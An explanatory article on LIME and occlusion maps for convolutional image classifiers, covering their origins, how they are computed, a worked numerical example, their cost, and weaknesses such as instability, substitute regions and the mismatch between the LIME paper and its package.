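# LIME and occlusion maps for convolutional networks: origins, mechanism and known weaknesses

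## What question do LIME and occlusion maps answer?

Occlusion maps and LIME are ways to find out which parts of an image led a classifier to its answer. An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "dog" or "ball". Both methods hide parts of the picture, run the altered copies through the classifier and record how its output changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus made occlusion maps by moving a grey square across photographs. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which hides many irregular patches at once and fits a simple model to the results.

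The classifiers in question are mostly convolutional networks. The one that Zeiler and Fergus built takes in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each of them three numbers (for red, green and blue), so the input is a list of 150,528 numbers. Eight layers of arithmetic follow. In the convolutional layers, small filters slide over the output of the layer below and respond where they meet a matching pattern. The network sets negative responses to zero and, in some layers, keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. The top layers combine what remains into one number for each of 1,000 classes, the class score. A last function, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities:

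P(c) = exp(s_c) / [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_C)]

Here s_c is the score of class c, and C is the number of classes. The probabilities add up to 1, so a class's probability can fall just because another class's score rises.

Training adjusts such a network's weights, the numbers inside its filters and top layers, until its outputs match the labels on a large collection of photographs (1.3 million in this case). The network contains no hand-written rule for recognising dogs. Anyone with a copy of it can read every weight, but few weights mean anything in isolation. The filters of the first layer act directly on pixels, so one can print them as small pictures. A weight in a higher layer multiplies the responses of other filters, which depend on the responses of yet others, and its effect on the answer varies from one photograph to the next. Zeiler and Fergus complained of "little insight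 into the internal operation" of these models. They wanted to know, for instance, whether a network was locating the object in a photograph or relying on the background, and one cannot tell this by reading the weights.

### Attribution by removal

In an invented example, a classifier with three classes is given a photograph of a dog on a lawn with a ball beside it. Its scores are 4 for "dog", 1.5 for "ball" and 0.5 for "cat", which the softmax converts into probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. When a grey square covers the dog's face, the score for "dog" falls to 1 and the other two scores don't change, so the probability of "dog" drops from 0.9 to 0.3. Covering the ball instead raises that probability to 0.96, and covering a piece of lawn lowers it to 0.89.

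Subtracting each new probability from the old one gives 0.6 for the face, −0.06 for the ball and 0.01 for the lawn. These numbers form an attribution, which gives each part of an input a score meant to measure how much that part contributed to the model's output. Each score answers a counterfactual question about how the output for this image would have differed if that part had been missing. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace this reasoning back to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every circumstance but one. The scores describe only the network, so 0.6 for the face is not evidence about how people recognise dogs or how they ought to.

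Removing part of an image is difficult because a convolutional network needs a value for every pixel. Any method that works by removal therefore requires three choices.

One choice is which regions to remove. They may be squares on a grid or superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels produced by a segmentation algorithm. This choice limits what the explanation can show. If one square covers a dog's whole face, for example, the explanation cannot distinguish the effect of the eyes from that of the nose.

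The next choice is the replacement value, which can be grey, black, the region's mean colour, a blur or a fill from an image generator. Some remove more of the region's content than others. Covert and colleagues point out that a blur leaves large, smooth objects such as mountains in place.

The method must then turn the changed outputs into scores. Fifty regions can be hidden or visible in 2^50 combinations, more than a quadrillion, which is too many to try. The method can instead hide each region alone and subtract, as above, or hide random combinations and estimate each region's contribution.

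An occlusion map plots the classifier's output for each position of a patch of uniform colour as it slides across the image. LIME hides random combinations of superpixels, often under grey or their mean colour, fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs, and uses the linear model's weights as scores. Covert and colleagues fit 26 methods into one scheme, which takes the features as given and treats the choice of output to explain (a prediction, say, or the model's error) as a separate decision. In their scheme, occlusion maps and LIME for images differ only in how they summarise the results. On photographs, the two methods also differ in their choice of regions.

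### Local and model-agnostic

Both methods are local: they explain one prediction for one image. A global explanation would describe the classifier's behaviour over a whole dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues ask that a local explanation match how the model behaves near the image being explained, and they warn that features which matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. The lawn might have no effect on the prediction for this photograph but a large effect for one where the dog has its back to the camera.

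They are also model-agnostic, meaning that they only need to feed images to the classifier and read its outputs, without using its weights or architecture. The same procedure works for a convolutional network, a random forest or a model on someone else's server, and it allows comparisons between models of different designs. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, lists applications to convolutional and recurrent networks, transformers and decision trees.

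Gradient methods, by contrast, use the calculus that adjusts weights during training to compute how fast a class score changes as each pixel changes by a tiny amount. The saliency map in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) shows these rates. Occlusion instead removes a whole region, and a network may barely respond to a tiny change in a dog's face but still fail to recognize the dog when the face is covered. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) moved the calculation to the last convolutional layer, where filters respond to parts of objects and the grid still records their position. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each filter's response map, uses these averages as weights to add the maps together, and discards negative values. This produces a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells for the networks they used most, in one forward pass and part of a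 backward pass. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heatmaps looked very similar to occlusion maps and took orders of magnitude less computation. However, Grad-CAM requires access to the network's internal layers and gradients, which neither occlusion nor LIME needs.

### Current use

Both methods appear most visibly in medical imaging, usually alongside Grad-CAM. In *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation*, Sravani and Koppu (2026) combined three convolutional networks to sort skin lesions into seven diagnostic categories and explained the predictions with LIME, occlusion and Grad-CAM. For occlusion, they moved a grey square of 28 pixels a side across a 224-pixel image in steps of 14, giving 225 positions. For LIME, they divided each image into 50 superpixels and ran the model on 2,000 altered copies. Both methods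 need many runs per image because they treat the model as a black box. *Predicting 2-year time to progression in diffuse large B cell lymphoma* (2025) applies occlusion to three-dimensional whole-body scans, using a cube of five voxels a side, filled with zeros and moved without overlap.

Use of these methods varies by specialty. Of the 36 health studies in the 2026 review *Explainable AI in healthcare*, about 12 used Grad-CAM, about 11 used LIME, and about 21 used SHAP, a relative of LIME that uses a rule from game theory to divide credit among features. Another 2026 review, *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, found Grad-CAM in 31 of 127 studies and LIME in one. Brain tumour research falls somewhere between. According to *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning*, Grad-CAM has become the default in that field and LIME has spread more slowly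 because it needs careful sampling, though researchers now routinely run it alongside Grad-CAM as a check.

Unlike most researchers, Sravani and Koppu graded their explanations. Their measure, the Trustworthiness Metric for AI, is the average intensity of the heatmap inside the lesion minus the average outside it. They take positive values as evidence that the predictions rest on the lesion. Whether that follows depends on which of at least four things one wants from an explanation.

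### Repeatability, robustness, local fit and faithfulness

Repeatability is agreement between explanations of the same image and model when only the random seed changes. The seed is the number that starts a computer's random draws. Suppose LIME ranks a dog's face first under one seed and its collar first under another. The photograph and the network are the same, so the disagreement can only come from LIME. The 2026 survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* mentions a study that used LIME to identify the brain structures behind a prediction of patients' cognition over five years, where the attributions were often unstable across runs. Occlusion maps are repeatable because they involve no random draws. Fixing the seed, as Sravani and Koppu did, lets other people reproduce the published figures but doesn't show how much they would change under another seed.

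Robustness is agreement between explanations when the image changes slightly and the prediction does not. If brightening a photograph by one per cent leaves the probability of "dog" at 0.90 but moves the highest score from the face to the lawn, the explanation is not robust. It is harder to tell whether the explanation method is at fault than with repeatability, because the network may in fact have reached the same probability in a different way. Knab and colleagues use "stability" for both properties and for sensitivity to changes in the model, though they note that users then cannot tell where an instability comes from. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of 361 papers, separates repeatability from robustness, calling them consistency and continuity respectively.

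Local fit applies only to LIME. It measures how closely the surrogate, the simple model that LIME fits, reproduces the classifier's outputs on perturbed images, which are copies with some regions (superpixels) replaced. A classifier might give "dog" a probability of 0.9 as long as either the face or the tail is visible, and 0.1 when both are hidden. A linear surrogate has to give each part a fixed weight. The best fit to the four possible cases, weighted equally, is a base of 0.3 plus 0.4 for the face and 0.4 for the tail. It predicts 0.7 when one part is missing, where the classifier gives 0.9, and an impossible probability of 1.1 for the intact photograph. Its R², the share of the variation in the outputs that it accounts for, is 0.67. Even a surrogate with a better fit would leave out anything that cannot be expressed as the presence or absence of superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues give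 the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" based on the tone of the whole picture.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model uses. It is easily confused with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. If the classifier in the example had learned to answer "dog" whenever it was given a lawn, a heatmap centred on the dog's face would look sensible but be wrong, because a faithful attribution would rank the lawn first, however absurd that looked. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language models, argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Such an explanation gives people no reason to check it.

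An explanation can be perfectly repeatable and have no connection with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compared maps from several popular methods with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture, and found that some of the maps were strikingly similar to it. The edge detector makes no use of the classifier. Given a photograph of a dog on a lawn, it will draw the same outline of the dog every time, even if the classifier responds only to the lawn.

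The same difficulty affects the skin-lesion measure. A program that coloured in the lesion on every image, without running the networks at all, would get the highest possible score. If the networks had relied on something next to the lesion, a faithful heatmap would score negatively. The measure is therefore better read as a test of plausibility. Testing faithfulness requires running the model again, for example after removing the highest-scoring regions to measure how far the prediction drops, or after keeping only those regions to check whether the prediction stays the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists these tests among several measures in use and describes the measures as inequivalent, so an attribution may do well on one and badly on another.

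## How is an occlusion map made, and where did the idea come from?

Researchers were explaining predictions by removing features several years before Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph. In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko of the University of Ljubljana published a method for models that work on tables of data, where a feature is a column such as age or sex. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, describe the calculation. It takes the model's prediction for one case, varies a single feature while the others keep their values, and averages the resulting predictions. The feature's score is the difference:

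score of feature i = f(x) − average of f(x) as feature i varies

Here x is the case and f(x) is the predicted probability. Suppose a model gives a woman in third class on the Titanic a 0.7 chance of survival, and an otherwise identical man a 0.1 chance. The average, 0.4, stands in for what the model would predict without the passenger's sex, so "female" scores 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Lemaire and colleagues published a method with the same basic approach in the same year.

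Štrumbelj and Kononenko, of the Ljubljana group, soon tested the one-feature approach extensively. In *Towards a Model Independent Method for Explaining Classification for Individual Instances* (2008), they reported several shortcomings and proposed an alternative that accounts for interactions between features. In their 2010 paper, they called the one-feature approach "myopic" and gave a small example. Someone who knows Boolean logic will say that "1 OR 1" equals 1, and will give the same answer if either one of the two values is hidden. Scored one at a time, both values therefore look irrelevant, although together they determine the answer.

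Their remedy was to consider every set of features. For each set, they compared the model's expected prediction when only those features are known with its expected prediction when none are, and they divided the effects of each combination equally among the features in it. The resulting scores are Shapley values, which come from game theory and are also the basis of SHAP. In an earlier version, published in *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values*, Strumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Sikonja (2009) retrained the classifier on each set of features. The 2010 version kept the original classifier and averaged over possible values of the missing features. Since n features form 2^n sets, it estimated the scores from a random sample.

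In *Explanation and Reliability of Individual Predictions*, Kononenko, Štrumbelj and colleagues (2013) summarize the group's view that removing one feature at a time takes little computation and works as long as the features do not interact. By then they had used their own method on predictions of breast cancer recurrence, among other things.

So the main weakness of removing inputs one at a time had already been described when occlusion maps appeared. Zeiler and Fergus cite none of this work in the 2014 conference version of their paper, and the two lines of research probably arose independently. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) later joined them by applying the 2008 method to images. It removes patches of k by k pixels because a network is likely to be fairly robust to the loss of a single pixel, which is also why an occlusion map needs a square.

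### Sliding the square

Let x be the image, c the class of interest and x(u,v) a copy of the image in which a grey square covers the pixels at position (u,v). The occlusion map M records the probability of c for each position:

M(u,v) = P(c | x(u,v))

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the class, the side of the square, its colour and the stride, which is the number of pixels that the square moves each time.
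2. Run the network on the intact image and record the probability of the class.
3. Put the square in the top left corner, run the network on this altered copy and record the probability again.
4. Move the square one stride to the right and repeat. At the end of a row, go back to the left edge and down by one stride.
5. Arrange the recorded probabilities in a grid that follows the positions of the square, and colour the grid as a heatmap.

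Zeiler and Fergus plotted M itself, so low values mark the regions that matter. Other authors subtract it from the probability for the intact image:

D(u,v) = P(c | x) − M(u,v)

High values then mark the regions that matter. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines occlusion as a difference of this kind, and Selvaraju and colleagues stored this difference at each position to make occlusion maps for comparison with Grad-CAM. They padded the image with zeros so that the map was the same size as the image. Covering some regions raised the score of the class they were explaining. They suggest that such regions may contain evidence for a competing class, as the ball did in the example of the dog on the lawn.

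When the stride is shorter than the side of the square, successive positions overlap. A 32-pixel square with a stride of 8 covers most pixels 16 times, in four positions across by four down. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* gives each pixel the average score of all the squares that cover it. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) does the same with a 5-by-5-pixel window and a stride of 1. Averaging makes the map smoother but also raises the scores of unimportant pixels near an important region. If 8 of the 16 squares covering a pixel of lawn also cover the dog's face and each lower the probability by 0.6, while the other 8 have no effect, the lawn pixel scores 0.3 only because it is near the face.

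Occlusion maps are repeatable because none of the five steps is random, but variants can lose this property. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* adds slight random noise inside its window instead of painting it grey, though most of the effect comes from a fixed operation that sets darker-than-average pixels to the mean colour.

### What it costs

The number of patch positions along each side of a square image is the image width minus the patch width, divided by the stride, plus one. For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and a stride of 8, that gives (224 − 32)/8 + 1 = 25. The map therefore takes 25 × 25 = 625 runs of the network, plus one for the intact image. Halving the stride to 4 raises the number of positions to 2,401, and a stride of 1 raises it to 37,249. With a stride of 32, the patches do not overlap and there are only 7 × 7 = 49 positions.

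*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), a paper on classifiers for very large images, gives the number of runs needed with non-overlapping squares as 1 + (L/w)², where L is the side of the image and w the side of the square. This number is the same wherever the evidence lies, because the method tests every square, including those that contain only empty background. With 32-pixel squares, an image 32,768 pixels on each side would take more than a million runs. The paper proposes searching large regions first, then dividing only some of them further.

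Gradient-based and similar methods are faster than occlusion. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) timed occlusion at 2.4 explanations per second on VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network, produced 204.1 per second. But occlusion is the easiest method in that comparison to program, and it works even on models whose gradients cannot be computed.

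Occlusion is fast enough for a few photographs, but the difference in speed matters more when the images are large and a laboratory wants a map for every slide. In *Beyond Occlusion*, Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) set out to replace occlusion in a system that looks for prostate cancer in scanned tissue. The system cuts each scan into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels and classifies every tile separately. Occlusion took 1.06 seconds per tile, while four methods that need a single pass took 0.04 to 0.11 seconds. For a scan with 1,499 tiles, that meant about 27 minutes instead of one to three. The team switched to HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, and cut the time for all 87 scans from 3.3 days to 2 hours.

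### The three photographs of 2013

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over three test images to see whether their network relied on the object or its surroundings. They made three maps for each image. The first shows the probability of the correct class at each position of the square. The second shows the most probable label at each position, including any wrong label the network predicts. The third shows the total response, at each position, of one filter in layer 5, the top convolutional layer. They chose the filter that responded most strongly to the unoccluded image.

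One photograph shows a Pomeranian, a small dog, with a ball. The strongest filter responded to the dog's face. When the square covered the face, both the filter's response and the probability of "Pomeranian" fell. "Pomeranian" remained the most probable label for most positions of the square, but when the square hid the face and left the ball in view, the most probable label became "tennis ball".

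In the other two photographs, the strongest filter and the final answer depended on different things. In a picture of a car whose correct label was "car wheel", the strongest filter responded to text on the car, but the probability of the correct class was most sensitive to the wheel. In a picture of an Afghan hound among several other objects, the strongest filter responded to faces, while the probability of "Afghan hound" depended on the dog. As the square moved over this picture, the most probable label varied among ten, including "Irish setter", "academic gown" and "ice lolly". Zeiler and Fergus attribute the mismatch to the classifier using many filters at once. A strong response from one filter is therefore poor evidence of what determines the answer, and covering parts of the image while watching the output tests that more directly.

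Zeiler and Fergus also used occlusion to check another technique, the deconvolutional network, which takes up much more of their paper. It starts from a single filter response in a chosen layer, sets all the other responses in that layer to zero and works back down to the pixels. At each layer it roughly reverses what the original network did, using a record of where the strongest response in each neighbourhood had been. The result is a picture of the pattern that activated the filter. If the picture shows a dog's face, covering the face in the photograph should weaken the filter's response. Covering it did weaken the response, and they took this as validation of their other pictures too.

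Three photographs are limited evidence, but the check does support the idea that the pictures point to the right place. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists deconvolution among the methods that fail a later test, in which the pictures should change substantially when random numbers replace the network's weights. A picture may mark the right place even though much of its detail comes from the photograph rather than from anything the network has learned.

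Zeiler and Fergus's answer to their main question is also weaker than they made it sound. They wrote that the examples "clearly show" that the network localises objects, and the 2014 version concludes that it is "not just using broad scene context". The maps show that covering the object lowered the probability of the correct class in these three cases, but Zeiler and Fergus don't explain how they picked the photographs or count how often the same thing happens across a larger set. They also leave out the size of the square and its stride, both of which affect the map. They didn't measure faithfulness, for example by making maps for a network known to rely on the background. Each value in an occlusion map correctly records what the network did with one altered image, but concluding what the network relied on in the original takes a further step, especially as a grey square is itself unusual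 in a photograph.

### Five dogs

The 2013 version of the paper contains one experiment in which occlusion yields numbers rather than pictures. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether the network had learned, without being programmed to, that one dog's left eye corresponds to another dog's left eye. They randomly chose five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part of the face in each, such as the left eye. For each photograph, they then subtracted the network's internal responses to the covered version from its responses to the original.

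If the network treats left eyes alike, covering the left eye should change each response in the same direction for every dog. Zeiler and Fergus kept only the sign of each change and compared all ten pairs of the five dog photographs. For each pair, they computed the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two lists differ. A lower distance means that the changes were more consistent between dogs.

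| Part covered | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random parts | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, covering an eye had a more consistent effect than covering random parts of the dog. The effect of covering the nose also seemed more consistent, but its range overlapped with the range for random parts. In layer 7, close to the output, the difference almost disappeared. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that the upper layers may distinguish between breeds. They conclude only that the network establishes "some degree of correspondence", and five photographs could hardly support a stronger claim. The 2014 version leaves out the experiment.

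### When either of two regions is enough

The "1 OR 1" problem carries over to images. Take the earlier classifier that needs only the face or the tail to give "dog" a probability of 0.9. Covering either part alone changes nothing, so the occlusion map is flat, and the two regions that decide the answer look no more important than the lawn. A larger square would reveal the dependence only if it could cover both at once. (If the classifier needed both parts, covering either would lower the probability, and each would get full credit for the same drop.)

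*Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses game theory to describe occlusion as measuring what a patch adds when all the other patches are present, ignoring every other combination. A patch that the network uses may therefore get a low value if other patches can substitute for it.

Sliding a square is better suited to detecting reliance on a compact object than reliance on context, which matters for the question Zeiler and Fergus asked. Backgrounds tend to repeat, so a small square on a lawn hides some grass and leaves plenty more around it. A network that relied heavily on grass could lose any one piece without changing its answer, whereas a picture of a dog usually has only one face to cover. One of their network's layer 5 filters shown in the paper does respond to the grass in the background and not to the objects in front of it.

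Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, measured how often a network has such substitutes. They divided each of the 50,000 validation photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, into 49 patches and searched for small sets of patches that were sufficient. A set counted as sufficient if a VGG network kept at least 90% of its original confidence when the rest of the picture was blacked out or heavily blurred, and if no smaller part of the set would do. About 80% of the photographs had a sufficient set of ten patches or fewer, roughly a fifth of the image. In one photograph of a goldfinch, the network could confidently identify the bird from any of three different regions.

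The widest search found two or more sufficient sets with no patch in common in about 18% of the photographs. Narrower searches found 11% and 13%, so an even wider one might find more. The paper also gives an average of nearly two separate sets per photograph, which is hard to reconcile with these percentages.

If an image has even two sufficient sets with no patches in common, covering any single patch leaves at least one of them intact. As long as showing the network more of the picture does not reduce its confidence, covering that patch can lower the confidence by at most a tenth. An occlusion map made with these patches would therefore be almost flat, even though the network needs only a small part of the image.

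Later work has found the same pattern with other networks and other ways of dividing the image. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) applies the 90% rule to superpixels and a newer network, ResNet50, and again finds several sufficient sets for a single photograph. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) argues that this should not be surprising, because a person could point to many parts of a picture of a peacock and say that each is enough to identify the bird, and there is no reason to assume that a network cannot do the same.

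Finding such substitutes requires hiding several regions of the image at once. With 49 patches, there are 1,176 ways to hide two, and far too many combinations in all to try. Shitole and colleagues limited their search by using a heatmap to choose which patches to try first and following only the most promising combinations.

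## How does LIME explain one image, step by step?

LIME also hides several regions at once, but in random combinations. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation ξ(x) of an image x as the solution of a minimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)]

"Argmin" refers to the g that makes the expression in brackets as small as possible. The other symbols have these meanings:

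- f is the classifier, reduced to the probability it gives to one class. Each further class needs a fit of its own.
- g is the surrogate model, and G is the family of models it comes from. Linear models, decision trees and lists of if-then rules all qualify, because people can read them.
- π_x gives each perturbed image a weight, which is larger for images closer to x.
- L measures how badly g reproduces the outputs of f. Errors on heavily weighted images count for more.
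- Ω(g) measures the complexity of g, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear model.

The classifier takes a full image z, while the surrogate takes only a mask z′. The mask is a list with one entry per superpixel, which is 1 if the superpixel stays visible and 0 if LIME paints over it.

For images, Ribeiro and colleagues use a linear g, which multiplies each entry of the mask by a coefficient, the superpixel's score, and adds up the results. L is a weighted sum of squared errors over all the perturbed images:

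L = Σ π_x(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]², with π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the original and the perturbed image, and σ is the kernel width, which controls how fast the weight falls as D grows.

LIME sets Ω to infinity for any surrogate with more than K non-zero coefficients, so an explanation can use at most K superpixels. Finding the best K exactly would mean trying every subset of that size, and 50 superpixels have about 10 billion subsets of ten. LIME approximates the answer with the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients. A strong penalty keeps most coefficients at exactly zero, and weakening it lets more superpixels in. Once the Lasso has selected K superpixels, an ordinary least-squares fit sets their coefficients.

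### From photograph to coefficients

Ribeiro's Python package, lime, had about 12,200 stars on GitHub in November 2026, according to Star History's page *marcotcr/lime*. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the package's default procedure for images in formulas. The source code, as reproduced on uithub, matches this description apart from small details.

The LIME package first divides the photograph into superpixels with the quickshift algorithm. Quickshift treats each pixel as a point in a space with three dimensions for colour and two for position, and groups the points around the places where they are densest. Garreau and Mardaoui work with roughly 100 superpixels per image.

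Next, the package draws 1,000 masks. The first keeps the whole image, and each of the others randomly keeps or hides each superpixel with equal probability. For each mask, the package builds a perturbed image by filling every hidden superpixel with that superpixel's mean colour, then runs the classifier on the result. Each run returns the probabilities of all classes, so the package uses the same 1,000 runs to fit a separate surrogate for each of the five most probable classes.

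The package then computes the weights. Its distance is the cosine distance between a mask and the mask of all ones, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. If s of d superpixels are hidden, this distance is 1 − √(1 − s/d), and the weight is

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2 · 0.25²))

The weight therefore depends only on the share of superpixels hidden, as Garreau and Mardaoui point out. If a small patch of sky and the dog's whole body are each one superpixel, hiding either one lowers the weight by the same amount.

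The last calculation is a ridge regression, a weighted least-squares fit with a penalty on the squares of the coefficients. By default, the package then highlights up to five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

### A worked example

Suppose the photograph of the dog has only three superpixels: the face, the ball and the lawn. These allow eight masks. In 1,000 draws, each mask would come up about 125 times, so fitting the surrogate to one copy of each gives nearly the same answer. The first four probabilities below come from the earlier example, and the other four are also invented. The last column gives the surrogate's predictions after the fit.

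| Face | Ball | Lawn | Probability of "dog" | Weight | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.0003 | 0.33 |

The surrogate has four unknowns: one coefficient for each superpixel and an intercept, b₀, which is its prediction when everything is hidden. At the minimum, the derivative of the weighted squared error with respect to each unknown is zero. This gives four equations:

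4.010 b₀ + 2.767 (b_face + b_ball + b_lawn) = 2.914

2.767 b₀ + 2.767 b_face + 1.764 (b_ball + b_lawn) = 2.541

2.767 b₀ + 2.767 b_ball + 1.764 (b_face + b_lawn) = 1.857

2.767 b₀ + 2.767 b_lawn + 1.764 (b_face + b_ball) = 1.958

Here 4.010 is the sum of all the weights, 2.767 is the sum over the masks that keep a given superpixel, and 1.764 is the sum over the masks that keep a given pair. The numbers on the right are weighted sums of the classifier's outputs, first over all masks and then over those that keep the face, the ball or the lawn. The solution is

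g = 0.33 + 0.61 · face − 0.07 · ball + 0.03 · lawn

The ridge penalty, left out here, would lower the face's coefficient by less than 0.01.

The package's documentation suggests reading coefficients as predicted changes in probability. If so, hiding the face and the ball together should lower the probability of "dog" to 0.90 − 0.61 + 0.07 = 0.36. The classifier actually outputs 0.40 for that mask.

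The coefficients differ from the earlier one-at-a-time scores of 0.60, −0.06 and 0.01 because they also reflect masks that hide two or three regions. If all eight masks had equal weight, the coefficients would be 0.61, −0.09 and 0.04, so the weights here move the ball and lawn coefficients part of the way back to their one-at-a-time scores. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) argues, from experiments rather than a proof, that LIME's coefficients approach the one-at-a-time scores as the kernel width shrinks to zero.

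The default picture would highlight the face and the lawn in the same way because both have positive coefficients, although the face's is about 20 times larger. It would leave out the ball, the only region that counts against "dog". A user can also show negative regions, set a minimum coefficient, or colour every superpixel by its coefficient to make a heatmap.

### The paper and the package

The LIME package did not handle images when Ribeiro first wrote about it. He added image code later, and that code differs from the paper at almost every step.

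| Step | 2016 paper | Default code |
|---|---|---|
| Superpixels | Any standard algorithm | Quickshift |
| Masks | A uniformly random number of visible superpixels | A probability of 1/2 for each superpixel |
| Replacement value | Grey | The superpixel's mean colour |
| Distance | L2 (Euclidean) for images | Cosine, between masks |
| Kernel | exp(−D²/σ²), with σ left open | exp(−D²/(2 · 0.25²)) |
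| Surrogate | Lasso to select K superpixels, then least squares | Ridge regression on all superpixels |
| Perturbed images | N, left open | 1,000 |

The code can select a subset of superpixels, but its default limit is 100,000, so in practice it keeps them all. The paper builds a restriction on length into the objective through Ω, whereas the code restricts only how many superpixels are displayed. Anyone who uses the package with its default settings therefore gets the procedure in the right-hand column, even if they cite the paper for it. The ecosyste.ms *Lime* page, last updated in May 2025, dates the most recent change to the code to July 2024.

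Other packages use the same name for different settings. Captum's *Lime*, written for PyTorch networks, draws 25 masks, paints hidden regions black, sets the kernel width to 1 and fits a Lasso with a penalty of 1. That penalty is too strong for probabilities. Under the usual definition, the Lasso sets every coefficient to zero unless the covariance between at least one superpixel's visibility and the output exceeds the penalty. Visibility is either 0 or 1, so its covariance with a probability is at most 0.25. The penalty can only work for outputs with a wider range, such as raw class scores.

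visualime draws 64 masks, also fills with black and fits a Bayesian form of ridge regression. Two of its four segmentation methods aim for 250 superpixels by default. Sixty-four outputs cannot determine 250 coefficients, so the regression's built-in preference for small coefficients has to settle the rest. A statement that researchers "used LIME" therefore leaves out much of what someone would need to reproduce the explanation.

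### How local is "local"?

The default kernel gives an image with half its superpixels hidden a weight of exp(−(1 − √0.5)² / (2 · 0.25²)), or 0.50. The weight is 0.98 with a tenth hidden, 0.87 with a quarter hidden and 0.14 with three quarters hidden. In principle, this seems a reasonable way to favor images close to the original.

In practice, though, the coin tosses produce almost no images close to the original. With 100 superpixels, 96% of masks hide between 40 and 60, and the weights in that range fall only from 0.67 to 0.34. About three masks in ten million hide 25 or fewer, so a run of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none apart from the intact image. Weighting raises the average number of superpixels kept only from 50 to about 51. The intact image, whose prediction LIME is supposed to explain, carries about 0.2% of the total weight.

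The coefficients therefore describe how the classifier behaves on images with about half their superpixels painted over. This may resemble its behaviour near the original photograph, but the procedure does not ensure that it does. A narrower kernel would not solve the problem, because it would only reduce the influence of distant images without adding nearby ones. The three-superpixel example makes the sampling look more local than it is, since four of its eight masks hide one region or none. The sampling described in the paper is also more local, because it chooses the number of visible superpixels uniformly at random, so about a quarter of the perturbed images would keep 75 or more out of 100.

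Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, describe the default samples as a shell around the image, with almost none close to it, and show how this can spoil an explanation. Their classifier gave a photograph of a hyena a probability of 99.46%, and they explained this prediction with 50, 100, 150 and 200 superpixels, averaging ten runs each time. With 50, the outputs on the perturbed images varied enough for the coefficients to single out certain regions. With more superpixels, the outputs bunched together, and the coefficients became smaller and more alike. This is probably because small patches in their own mean colours form a mosaic in which the hyena is still easy to recognise, so hiding half the superpixels may hardly change the classifier's output, leaving little variation for the linear model to fit.

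Published accounts of the kernel disagree, sometimes enormously. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, use the Euclidean distance between masks with the same width of 0.25. With 20 superpixels, a half-masked image then has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, compared with 0.50 under the package's kernel, and hiding a single superpixel reduces the weight to about 10⁻⁷. They conclude that the ridge penalty overwhelms the data and pushes the coefficients towards zero. That is true of their kernel, but under the package's kernel 1,000 images have a combined weight of about 500, so a penalty of 1 makes little difference.

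Knab and colleagues also give the Euclidean distance as standard. Rashid and colleagues use the cosine version but omit the factor of 2, which would lower the weight of a half-masked image to 0.25. The package may have contributed to the confusion, because a comment in its image code describes the kernel as taking Euclidean distances, while the code passes it cosine distances. A kernel width is hard to interpret unless the distance and formula are also given.

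### A guitar and a tree frog

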